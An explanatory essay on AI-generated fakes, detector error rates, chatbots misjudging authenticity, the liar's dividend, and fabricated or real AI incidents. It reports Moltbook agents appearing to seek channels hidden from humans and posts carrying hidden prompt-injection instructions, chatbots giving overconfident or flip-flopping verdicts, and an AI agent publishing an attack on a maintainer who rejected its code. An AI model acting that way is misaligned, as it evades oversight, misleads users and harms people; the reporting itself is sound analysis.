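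Software can also judge whether text is AI-generated, but it tends to work better on longer passages, according to a Reuters Institute article. The article describes a short snippet that a detector rated as 100% AI-generated, but with low confidence. Warnings are often short, so detectors may be less reliable on them.

Even a detector that always recognized machine-written text would be little help in judging whether a warning is true. It should flag a genuine transcript of a chatbot giving dangerous advice, because the chatbot wrote most of it, but it would miss a fake in which a forger typed the chatbot's half by hand. A good detector would probably also have flagged the accurate, AI-written email about the Medicare breach. Server logs are even harder to judge, because software writes the genuine ones and a forger may change only a single time or address, which only comparison with a matching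 record would reveal.

In 2026 the International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based association of researchers, combined 24 randomized trials of AI-generated misinformation, with 33,801 participants according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026). Two of the panel's researchers, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), write in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that people find deepfakes less credible than they did a few years ago but often find false AI-generated text more credible than true information. For text warnings, the greater danger may therefore be that people believe false ones, even as they increasingly dismiss genuine recordings.

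Valenzuela and Herasimenka call the new scepticism about images useful. It may be, but people could believe fewer fakes either because their judgement has improved or because they have become more suspicious in general. Valenzuela and Herasimenka favour giving people brief explanations and reminders about AI errors before they meet a falsehood. This lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, but the same doubt applies. Anyone who wants to use it without harming true warnings also needs to know how much it lowers belief in accurate messages.

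### How detectors work and where they fail

Developers build a typical detector by showing a program many files labelled real or synthetic until it finds patterns that separate them. In a picture, these may be regularities in texture or colour too slight for a person to see. The program gives each new file a score, and the user or developer chooses a cut-off above which the file counts as synthetic. A detector, like a person, therefore has both a sensitivity and a bias.

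Detectors look for patterns left by the generators their developers had available, and a new generator may leave different traces, or fewer. Social networks and messaging apps also compress uploaded files, which can erase the traces a detector needs and add blocky or blurred patches that resemble them. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated online in 2024, gave early evidence that detectors do worse outside the laboratory. Open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on it than on older test sets.

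Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) compared people and detectors directly in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*. A judge had asked them for a deepfake of himself chopping wood, and detectors had failed to recognize the results as fake, perhaps because the camera moved and the axe sometimes hid his face. They then recruited volunteers to film themselves at home on their own devices, doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet, and used publicly available tools to make face-swapped versions. They tested 95 detectors and 200 people on these clips and on a standard set of YouTube videos.

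| Who judged | Standard videos | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Several people combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| All detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

On the home videos, detectors were barely better than guessing. People still did well, and combining about six people's ratings of each clip raised accuracy by 14 points, because mistakes partly cancel out when people make different ones. Adding the detectors did not raise accuracy on these videos any further, but it removed the remaining confident mistakes.

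People and detectors also tended to make opposite mistakes. When only people, as a group, were confidently wrong, they had usually taken a fake clip for a real one. In the eight cases where only the detectors were confidently wrong, they had called a real clip fake. Eight cases are few, but *Is this real?* found that another video detector, which scored near chance, also tended to call real clips fake. University of Florida (2026) describes what appears to be the same research and reports that detectors scored up to 97% on still faces, so a detector's success with pictures is a poor guide to how it will perform on video.

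All of these videos focused on faces, but a film of a delivery robot hitting a cyclist might show none. Detectors can also err towards accepting fakes. When Tan and colleagues ran three image detectors on their photographs of evidence, the detectors accepted at least 97.5% of the real pictures, but the best caught only 9.2% of the fakes and the worst caught none. Detectors have done better on voices. The one that Müller and Choong ran beside their game was right 94.5% of the time, but it was their own system, and its accuracy fell to about 84% on speech from the kind of model that now dominates open-source voice generation.

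A detector's errors sometimes have more to do with the score it uses as a cut-off than with its ability to separate real images from fake ones. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested three open-source detectors on 2,000 images from a generator released after the detectors were trained, and on 2,000 older photographs taken by people. One detector had a published accuracy of 89.2% and had scored about 75% in an earlier independent test. In this test its accuracy was 53.7%, because it caught only 7.5% of the synthetic images. Its scores separated the synthetic images from the photographs, but most of the synthetic images fell below the standard cut-off. Moving the cut-off would have greatly improved its accuracy, but choosing the new one requires labelled images from the new generator, which someone checking an urgent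 warning is unlikely to have.

People may defer to software even when it is wrong. *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with 15,016 participants in which seeing a detector's prediction made people more accurate overall, but a wrong prediction often made them less accurate. Some detectors may also be fraudulent. *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (The Star, 2026) describes a tool that rated a human-written report on the war between the United States and Iran as 88% AI, then offered to remove the supposed traces for a fee. Someone could use such a result to discredit an authentic report.

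### Why most flagged items can be genuine

A good detector can still be wrong about most of the items it flags when fakes are rare. If 50 of the 1,000 items reaching an office are fake, and a detector is right about 90% of fakes and 90% of genuine items, it will flag 45 fakes and 95 genuine items. About 68% of the 140 flagged items would then be genuine. If half the items were fake, as in most experiments, that share would be 10%.

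The next table applies the same calculation, still with 50 fakes in 1,000 items, to error rates that researchers have measured.

| Who judges | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flagged items that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector, 90% right on both kinds | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| People judging photographs of evidence (Tan and colleagues) | 33 | 340 | 91% |
| More suspicious open-source detector (Ali) | 43 | 160 | 79% |
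| More cautious open-source detector (Ali) | 40 | 52 | 57% |
| At least two of three open-source detectors agree (Ali) | 35 | 16 | 31% |

Requiring two detectors to agree cuts the number of genuine items flagged to 16 while still catching 35 of the 50 fakes. When Ali required all three to agree, they flagged no genuine photographs but caught only 6.5% of the fakes. A commercial detector from the company Hive did better alone, catching 84% of a smaller set of synthetic images and flagging none of 200 genuine ones. However, zero errors in 200 images is still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 1.83%. At that rate, 29% of the flagged items in this example would be genuine. The genuine photographs also dated from 2014 or earlier, so the same rates may not hold for a screenshot taken on a modern phone.

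The result depends on how common fakes are in a particular channel. In the water company's worst case, 1,070 warnings arrive and only 80 are true. A tool that was right about 90% of true warnings and 90% of fabricated ones would pass 72 of the true warnings and 99 of the fabricated ones. If a message passed, the officer's belief in it would rise from 7.5% to 42%, well above the 10% at which she should act. Of the 899 messages the tool flagged, only 8 would be true. So a tool that can do harm in a channel where most messages are honest can be very useful in one full of hoaxes. No existing detector can sort true warnings from fabricated ones this way, because detectors estimate only whether AI made a file.

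### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Many people ask a chatbot instead of using specialist tools. In June 2025, soon after Israel attacked Iran, an AI-generated video on X appeared to show drone footage of a bombed-out airport in Israel. One post of it drew almost 7 million views. Hundreds of users asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether the video was real. Researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council policy group, tabulated more than 300 of Grok's replies. The American broadcaster NPR reported that the answers sometimes changed from one minute to the next, with one reply calling the damage probably real and another calling the video probably inauthentic.

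A reply that varies so much carries little information about the video. Anyone who dislikes the first answer can also ask again and post a screenshot of the one they prefer. Grok was more consistent when it drew on Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write. But it was then repeating those users' judgement, so its reply should not be counted as independent confirmation of the note.

Chatbots have also called real images fake. During protests in Los Angeles that month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, shared a photograph of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor. Some users suspected that it was AI-generated and asked ChatGPT, which answered that it was fake. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose team authenticated the photograph, told NPR in the same story on The Public's Radio that people online had then accused Newsom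 of sharing a fake. Farid uses chatbots in his own work to recognize objects and architectural styles, and checks their answers. When reporters sent pictures of the war to several chatbots, Anthropic's Claude replied that it could not determine whether they were authentic, which was probably more useful than a verdict.

Newer models have tended strongly to call pictures real, at least under test conditions. Tan and colleagues gave their photographs to four leading models of late 2025. In 800 decisions about genuine pictures, the models never called one fake, but they caught only 44% of the synthetic pictures on average, and 5.9% of those from the hardest generator. A verdict of "synthetic" from one of these models is therefore strong evidence. If the forger may have used the hardest generator, a verdict of "real" has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.941, or about 1.06, in favour of a genuine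 picture, so it should barely change a reader's estimate of whether the picture is genuine.

The models' explanations could easily persuade people anyway. The models nearly always reported high confidence, and they were right less often when they were more confident. GPT-5.1 justified 96% of its "real" verdicts with stock phrases about natural lighting or the absence of AI artefacts, which would fit almost any photograph. One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate beside neatly diced raw tomatoes. All four models called it real with high confidence, but a human participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. Later models may do better.

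Asking several chatbots whether a picture is real adds less than it seems to, because they often make the same mistakes. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic pictures, about four times as many as they would have if their errors had been independent. Their agreement is therefore closer to one opinion than to four independent ones. People's errors overlapped much less with the models', so a second opinion from a person was more useful. But most of the people and most of the models were both wrong on 15.2% of the pictures. For those, an investigator would need evidence from outside the picture, such as the original file or the damaged object itself.

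## When genuine evidence is called fake

People sometimes reject genuine evidence by mistake, but anyone it embarrasses also has a reason to call it fake. In 2019, the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that liars gain from dismissing genuine evidence this way. They expected the benefit to grow as the public learned about deepfakes, because people who know how easily a video can be forged are more likely to believe that a genuine one is fake.

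Calling genuine evidence fake is a tactic older than deepfakes. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives examples from 2017. Spain's foreign minister responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos, and an American mayor called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes". Syria's president at the time, Bashar al-Assad, tried to discredit an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days", which was an exaggeration then but is much closer to the truth now.

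### Tesla and the recordings of Elon Musk

In 2023 the excuse appeared in a lawsuit about an AI system. Walter Huang, an engineer at Apple, died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, while Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. Federal investigators concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that Huang had not reacted, probably because he was playing a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. Huang's family sued Tesla. What the company had led drivers to believe about Autopilot mattered to the case, so the family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, under oath about his public claims. At a conference in 2016, for example, he had said that Tesla's cars could already drive themselves more safely than a person could.

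Tesla opposed the questioning. Its lawyers wrote that Musk could not recall the details of the statements and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of many deepfake videos and audio recordings. This argument relied on his fame, not on a flaw in any particular recording. In a tentative ruling in April 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling". She reasoned that accepting it would let Musk and other famous people say whatever they liked in public and then escape responsibility because a recording might be fake. She tentatively ordered him to answer questions for up to three hours. Tesla settled with the family for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, just as the trial was due to begin, so no jury weighed the recordings.

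Musk had made the 2016 statement in front of an audience, more than a year before the word "deepfake" came into use. The family could have found many witnesses if Tesla had persisted. Someone who received dangerous advice in a private conversation with a chatbot has no such witnesses, so the same excuse would be much harder to answer.

### Testing whether the excuse works

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments to test how 15,287 American adults respond to such claims. Each participant read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement, written by the researchers, that falsely called the report misinformation or a deepfake.

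The statement came in two versions, each reflecting a different way the excuse might work. One was meant to create uncertainty and included the line "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there" (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*). The other was meant to rally the politician's supporters by blaming opponents for the story. Participants then said whether they would support the politician, vote for them, donate money and defend them against critics. The next table gives the gain in a combined score, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing.

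| How participants learned of the scandal | Experiment | Creating uncertainty | Rallying supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text | November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Text | Four experiments combined | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video | February 2021 | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |
| Video | November 2022 | No reliable gain | 0.14 |

Political psychologists regard an effect of 0.2 as medium-sized. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about a politician's scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who also read a false denial, 32% to 34% said this.

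Schiff and colleagues expected the rallying version to work mainly on members of the politician's own party. It raised support most among them, by 0.28 standard deviations, but also by 0.17 among members of the opposing party. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, two experiments in 2020 suggested that people are more likely to doubt a scandal that hurts their own party, whatever the evidence. But a denial can evidently also persuade people who feel no loyalty to the person making it. This matters for AI companies, which have far fewer devoted followers than a political party.

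It is less clear that the politicians gained support because fakes exist. In another experiment in October 2021, Schiff and colleagues compared the uncertainty version with an apology and with a flat denial that did not mention misinformation. Claiming misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologizing, but only 0.06 more than the flat denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a flat denial works as well, liars may gain no more than they would have before deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that flat denials may also have become more convincing now that people expect to meet fakes, which their experiments could not test.

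People may also support a politician who denies a scandal even if they don't believe the denial, perhaps because they like someone who fights back. The early experiments found no significant change in belief. The last one used a more precise question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share of people who thought so fell from 44% to 36% after the uncertainty version and 35% after the rallying version.

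The false claims did not lower people's general trust in the media compared with no response. Trust had little room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of those who saw no response said they trusted the media. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, possibly because a politician who apologizes confirms that the journalists were right.

Fact-checking seemed to remove the benefit. In one experiment, the politician's gain in support dropped from 0.08 standard deviations to almost nothing among participants who also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim. However, the original gain was already small and of borderline significance, so there was little for the fact-check to remove. Participants also read the fact-check straight after the lie, whereas a real one may appear days later. An AI incident may never be fact-checked, because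 independent fact-checkers usually cannot see the developer's logs.

### Why video resisted the excuse, and whether it still does

Schiff and colleagues think that false denials mostly failed against video because people considered video hard to fake. The wording of the denials may also have contributed, since a politician responding to a text report only had to call it false, while one responding to a video had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a more elaborate story. About half of the clips were also somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe what they have come across before.

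Schiff and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before realistic video generators were widely available. The one case in which calling a video fake worked came in that last month. Growing awareness might explain this, since only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes by then, compared with 22% in February 2021. But elections had just taken place, and the researchers had recruited these participants through a different survey company, either of which could also explain the result.

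Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, revisited the question with data from 182 people in Germany in early 2024. Participants watched a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech, and read that the politician was allegedly drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, participants rated the two politicians 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Those who read the false claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

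Part of this large difference probably comes from the comparison with an apology. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so it may have lowered the ratings by itself, and Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent. In their own analysis, belief that the video was fake accounts for only about a sixth of the difference (0.20 of 1.22 points). Slurred speech is also something a bad deepfake might produce. Most of the participants were students, and few would have known the politicians, which may have made them easier to persuade than the American participants had been. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the idea that the excuse doesn't work for video, but it doesn't establish how well it works. It seems to be the only direct follow-up on video from 2025 or 2026, and its data predate the best current generators.

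The accusation can also come from someone other than the person in the video. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine speech about the European Union's climate policy by Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official. Some then read an invented fact-check that called the speech inaccurate, and others read one that called the video a deepfake made by the climate lobby. Both lowered the video's credibility to a similar extent, even though participants found the deepfake accusation less credible than the accusation of inaccuracy. The effect was still there three days later, although support for the policy did not change. An accuser may therefore not need to be very convincing to make an audience doubt a genuine video. The result also complicates the hopeful finding about fact-checks, because a liar can imitate their format.

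### What this means for incidents recorded in text

Most evidence of an AI incident is text, the medium in which the excuse worked. Schiff and colleagues made their text reports by transcribing the video clips, so participants read what a person had supposedly said without hearing the voice or seeing the face. Someone reading a leaked chat transcript is in much the same position. A user could film the screen while scrolling through the conversation, but viewers might trust that less than footage of a person speaking, because a forger would only have to fake the page.

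Nobody has run these experiments with an AI developer in place of a politician. A developer might be more persuasive because people know it holds the logs, or less persuasive because they expect a company to protect its products. The politicians' scandals were about offensive remarks, and people may be less forgiving when a product has injured someone.

Bayes' rule shows how much a denial should count. Suppose a company denies every forged transcript and half of the genuine ones. Its denial then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of forgery, so a reader who was 80% sure that a transcript was genuine should drop to about 67%. If companies learn that denial works and start to deny every genuine transcript as well, the ratio falls to 1 and the reader should stay at 80%, even when the denial is true. Honest companies therefore have a reason to want false denials exposed and to support their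 own denials with evidence, such as the matching part of the log.

### Warnings that make people doubt everything

Chesney and Citron's prediction that public education would help liars is partly testable. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments run in 2020. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

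The warning made people more suspicious of both versions. It raised average agreement that the video was fake by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording, on a seven-point scale. The difference between the increases was not statistically significant, so the warning did not measurably help people tell the versions apart.

In the second experiment, 1,925 people watched a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was fake from 24% to 35%. People who had seen the warning were also 14 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when Ternovski and colleagues later asked whether Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

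Participants could reasonably have taken a warning directly above a video as a hint about that video, even though the text said only that deepfakes exist. Outside an experiment, people are more likely to hear about deepfakes on the news and see a particular clip days or weeks later. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) separated the warning from the items being judged a little more. In November 2023, some of the study's 897 Canadian participants watched a two-minute video about how ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator, could produce political disinformation. All participants then judged eight news items, four of them genuine, each consisting of a headline and a picture.

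The video raised by 16% the odds that a participant would call an item false. If people would otherwise have called half of the items false, the share would rise to about 54%. Participants became more suspicious of genuine and false items alike, and their sensitivity was close to zero with or without the video (0.14 and 0.12). The increase in suspicion was much smaller than the one Ternovski and colleagues found. It is also somewhat fragile, because it was not significant when Tulin and colleagues calculated a bias score for each person instead of analysing each answer.

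Watching synthetic videos may have a similar effect. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed clearly labelled AI-generated videos to some of their 100 participants and videos made by people to the rest. Both groups then watched videos made by people. Those who had first seen AI-generated videos reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic and less confidence in their own judgement. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, also found that people look at videos differently once they know that some may be fake. Labels are still worth having, but they don't stop this doubt from spreading to videos made by people.

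Warnings also provide limited protection against fakes. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), participants watched a deepfake and then judged whether someone was guilty. Most relied on what the video showed even though the researchers had told them beforehand that it was fake, including people who said they believed the warning. The design of the task might partly explain this. Still, a general warning could make people trust genuine recordings less while fakes keep much of their influence. Ternovski and colleagues suggest looking for other methods, such as teaching people to consider where a video came from, a question people could also ask about a server log.

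### Lies and honest mistakes

Many people who call genuine evidence fake believe what they are saying. Ternovski and colleagues describe a 2021 case in which police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of trying to get high-school cheerleaders thrown off their team by making a deepfake of them vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence that the video had been manipulated, and the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye". Hameleers and Marquart describe a genuine video from March 2022 in which Vladimir Putin's hand seemed to glitch as it moved towards a microphone. Supporters of Ukraine had a motive to believe the video was fake, but they were also reacting to a visible glitch when they concluded that he was a hologram.

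Such mistakes can have serious consequences even if nobody planned them. Schiff and colleagues note that an allegation that a video of Gabon's president was a deepfake helped bring about an attempted coup. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on the war in Sudan, separates real deepfakes from "perceived" ones, which are material that people believe or allege to be fake. In Sudan, mistaken beliefs that a recording is fake are hard to correct because people have little trust in institutions that could vouch for the recording.

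In March 2026, people mistook genuine videos of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, for AI fabrications. He responded with another video, which was called "proof of life" in a news headline quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*. The new video was weak evidence for anyone who already thought his office was releasing synthetic ones. Independent witnesses who had met him in person could have provided stronger evidence. Some doubters may have been propagandists, but many were probably sincere and would have had no way to check for themselves.

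Donald Trump suggested that images of an attack on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, might be AI-made. This case is harder to classify because outsiders cannot know what he believed. The attack was real, but it happened in 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, when plenty of synthetic footage was circulating, so an ordinary viewer could sincerely have doubted the images. An American president, however, can ask intelligence agencies to check, and Trump had an interest in how the public saw the war. Whatever he believed, his remark gave people who wanted to dismiss the images a reason to do so.

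A lie differs from a mistake in what the speaker believes, and the best outward sign of that belief is often how easily the speaker could have checked. A customer who wrongly dismisses a company's report as fake may have no access to any record, but a developer that dismisses a customer's transcript can usually look up the conversation. A developer that calls the transcript a forgery without looking is at best careless.

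The distinction also affects which response will help. Better evidence may persuade someone who is honestly mistaken, but it won't persuade a liar, so it has to reach the liar's audience instead. The two problems are connected, because such a lie succeeds only if other people sincerely find it plausible.

### Synthetic doubt in court

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) uses "synthetic doubt" to mean a legal objection that a piece of digital evidence may be AI-generated or altered. Even if the objection fails, it may help the objector by delaying the case, forcing the other side into an expensive argument between experts, or persuading the judges to give the evidence less weight. The objection takes only a sentence to make, but to answer it the other side may have to obtain the original file, the recording device and the hosting platform's records, then pay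 an expert to examine them and testify.

Defendants made similar arguments before deepfakes existed. Ali places the liar's dividend in the tradition of the "Trojan Horse defence", in which the accused says that malicious software put the incriminating files on his computer. Forensic examiners have developed ways to test that claim, but they have done much less work on testing claims that evidence is deepfaked. When Guy Reffitt stood trial for bringing a handgun to the US Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021, his lawyer argued that evidence against him might be AI-generated, but the jury convicted him.

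Judges could require full forensic proof for every recording, but Dashti argues that this would exclude much genuine evidence, especially from war zones, where witnesses film on ordinary phones and platforms delete or compress what they upload. Judges could instead ignore every objection until the objector proved that the evidence was fake, but that would be unfair to people who face a real forgery and have neither the original file nor the money for an expert.

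Dashti proposes a procedure between these extremes for the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. The side presenting the evidence first gives a basic account of where it came from and why it is authentic. An objector who wants closer scrutiny must then give a concrete reason to suspect that particular item, beyond the fact that deepfakes exist. If the reason is good enough, the judges order a review in proportion to the importance of the evidence and the seriousness of the doubt. They may consider a detector's result, but it is not decisive.

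The most contentious part is requiring the objector to give a reason. The court's founding treaty forbids judges to shift the burden of proof onto the accused, and a defendant could argue that the requirement does this. Dashti replies that the defendant only has to say what looks wrong, without proving anything false, and that the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. It is uncertain whether judges would agree, because the court has not yet ruled on a deepfake objection.

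The same test would be easier to justify in a civil lawsuit against a company, which lacks the protections of a criminal defendant. Tesla's argument would have failed the test because its lawyers pointed to Musk's fame and not to anything suspicious in a recording. In a dispute over a chatbot's advice, if the developer still had the conversation on its servers, a judge could reasonably expect it to compare that copy with the customer's screenshot and identify the words that differ before alleging forgery.

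## When fabricated AI incidents are believed

People also make the opposite mistake of believing fabricated reports of AI incidents. Two such stories spread widely in the first five weeks of 2026. One was about AI agents plotting against humanity, and the other about an algorithm that picked out desperate delivery drivers and paid them less.

### The uprising on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents could post and people could watch, opened in late January 2026. Many of the agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on its owner's computer and can manage files and send messages. Owners usually gave an agent a few personality traits and told it to join, as Huamani explained in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026).

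Within days, screenshots from the site were circulating widely. Agents appeared to write about overthrowing humans, start a religion called Crustafarianism, and ask for encrypted channels that people could not read. Kahn (2026) collected some of the headlines, including one from a science website about a threatened "total purge" of humanity. Elon Musk wrote that the world was seeing the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, was delighted by the site at first but later called it a "dumpster fire".

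The requests for secret channels caused particular alarm. A researcher traced the three most viral screenshots of them and found that two led back to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, while the third showed a post that did not exist. The marketers had an obvious motive, since an app for private conversations between agents is easier to sell if agents seem to want one. Three screenshots are too few to show how much of the rest was fake.

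The security company Wiz examined the whole site. Its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, describes a key that researchers found in the code the site sent to every visitor's browser. The key opened the entire database, which listed about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Nothing stopped an owner from registering millions more. Gal Nagli, who led the work, told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million. A person could also post as an agent, without using AI, by sending the site a simple request.

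The same key let outsiders pose as any agent and rewrite any post. Nagli proved this by changing the title and text of a live post. This undermined the usual way of checking a screenshot, which is to compare it with the original page. While anyone could edit the page, the comparison couldn't prove that an agent had written the words or that the screenshot was forged.

Even a post that an agent had actually written was poor evidence of a plot. Kahn points out that the models behind the agents were trained on human writing, including science fiction and Reddit threads in which people ask to continue a conversation in private. The models were not learning anything new from Moltbook, so a request for a secret channel was probably just the kind of text they would produce on a forum for bots.

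Kahn also interviewed Dhruv Batra, who had experienced a similar panic. In 2017, Batra and his colleagues at Facebook trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls, and the chatbots drifted into a shorthand that looked like gibberish. The researchers adjusted the experiment because they wanted chatbots that could bargain with people, but newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the chatbots down, and many suggested that it had done so out of fear. Batra noted that the Moltbook agents' training data had probably included those news stories.

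An agent that only imitates a plotter can still do damage if it has access to its owner's files, as Kahn acknowledges. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, told Huamani that Moltbook was probably a mix of human writing, AI writing and AI writing that people had steered. He added that agents able to carry out tasks by themselves already existed.

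### The security failure behind the spectacle

While readers worried about an uprising, Moltbook's database exposed login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and about 4,000 private conversations, some of which contained keys to other companies' services. Anyone who could edit a popular post could hide instructions in it for the agents that read it, a technique called prompt injection. One analysis found hidden instructions in 2.6% of posts. Elsewhere, criminals had uploaded 14 OpenClaw add-ons that posed as cryptocurrency tools and infected computers, according to Nolan (2026) in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*.

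Security researchers told Nolan that the strange conversations were a distraction from all this. People who took the screenshots at face value made a false acceptance. Once they learned that some of the plotting was staged, they had an excuse to dismiss Moltbook as theatre and ignore the genuine warnings about it. George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, avoided both mistakes. He called the conversations mostly a performance, and partly faked, but thought the site still deserved attention as a warning.

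The first error is much better documented than the second, partly because nobody counted the people who ignored the security warning. Moltbook's maintainer, who most needed to hear it, did respond. Wiz first made contact at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the two had closed the last hole by 01:00. The public excitement did no harm at that step because Wiz used a private message. It could have done more harm to the owners, who needed to replace their keys but were probably reading about the machines' religion.

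### The delivery-app whistleblower

In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer accused an unnamed food-delivery company of cheating its customers and drivers. The worst allegation was that an algorithm gave each driver a "desperation score" and stopped offering well-paid orders to drivers who seemed willing to accept anything. The post received about 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views.

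Casey Newton wrote to the user hoping for a scoop, as he recounts in *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, published in his technology newsletter, Platformer. The supposed whistleblower answered within nine minutes and soon sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred, followed the next morning by an 18-page technical paper, marked "Confidential" on every page, that described the system behind the score.

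Newton admits that the paper fooled him at first. It was full of charts and formulas, like many AI papers he had read, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. Its claims grew more outrageous as it went on, but he wanted the story to be true and took them as proof. By the end, the paper also supported every other allegation in the Reddit post, including some that did not belong in a description of software. This agreement was weak evidence, since the same person had supplied both the paper and the post. Newton grew suspicious only after the source asked when he would publish and could not name a colleague who might help explain the paper.

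Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Chatbots are usually bad at recognizing AI-made pictures, but Gemini can detect an invisible watermark that Google's image generator adds, and it answered that Google's AI had made or edited most or all of the picture. This test would have found nothing if the forger had used a generator without that watermark. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source said goodbye and later deleted the Signal account he had been using to message Newton. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company read the paper and explained that companies don't write down sinister plans in this way.

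The exchange took up parts of two days, and Newton then had to find an expert to read the paper. He estimates that AI could have produced the paper in minutes and the badge in seconds. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton that the time he spent had come at the expense of real leads. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes another journalist who exchanged messages with the same person. It reports that this person circulated the paper to reporters in the hope that one would publish it.

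The hoax also caused problems for the companies. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, denounced the alleged practice before many people knew the post was false, according to Fortune (2026). Although the forged badge named a competitor, a DoorDash executive told Axios that the company wanted readers to know the post was not about it (*DoorDash responds to AI hoax*, 2026). Uber Eats denied the allegations too. Both denials were true, but a guilty company would probably also have denied the allegations.

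### A real attack with invented quotations

The next case involved a genuine AI incident, but a news article about it contained fabricated evidence. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun, which he identified as an AI agent. The project requires a person to be involved in each new contribution, and it had set this task aside for beginners. The account's blog then published an attack of about 1,100 words, accusing him of shutting out AI contributors.

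On Friday 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack containing made-up quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had invented them because it couldn't read his site, which blocks AI programs. One of the article's two writers took responsibility, saying he had been ill and in a hurry and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

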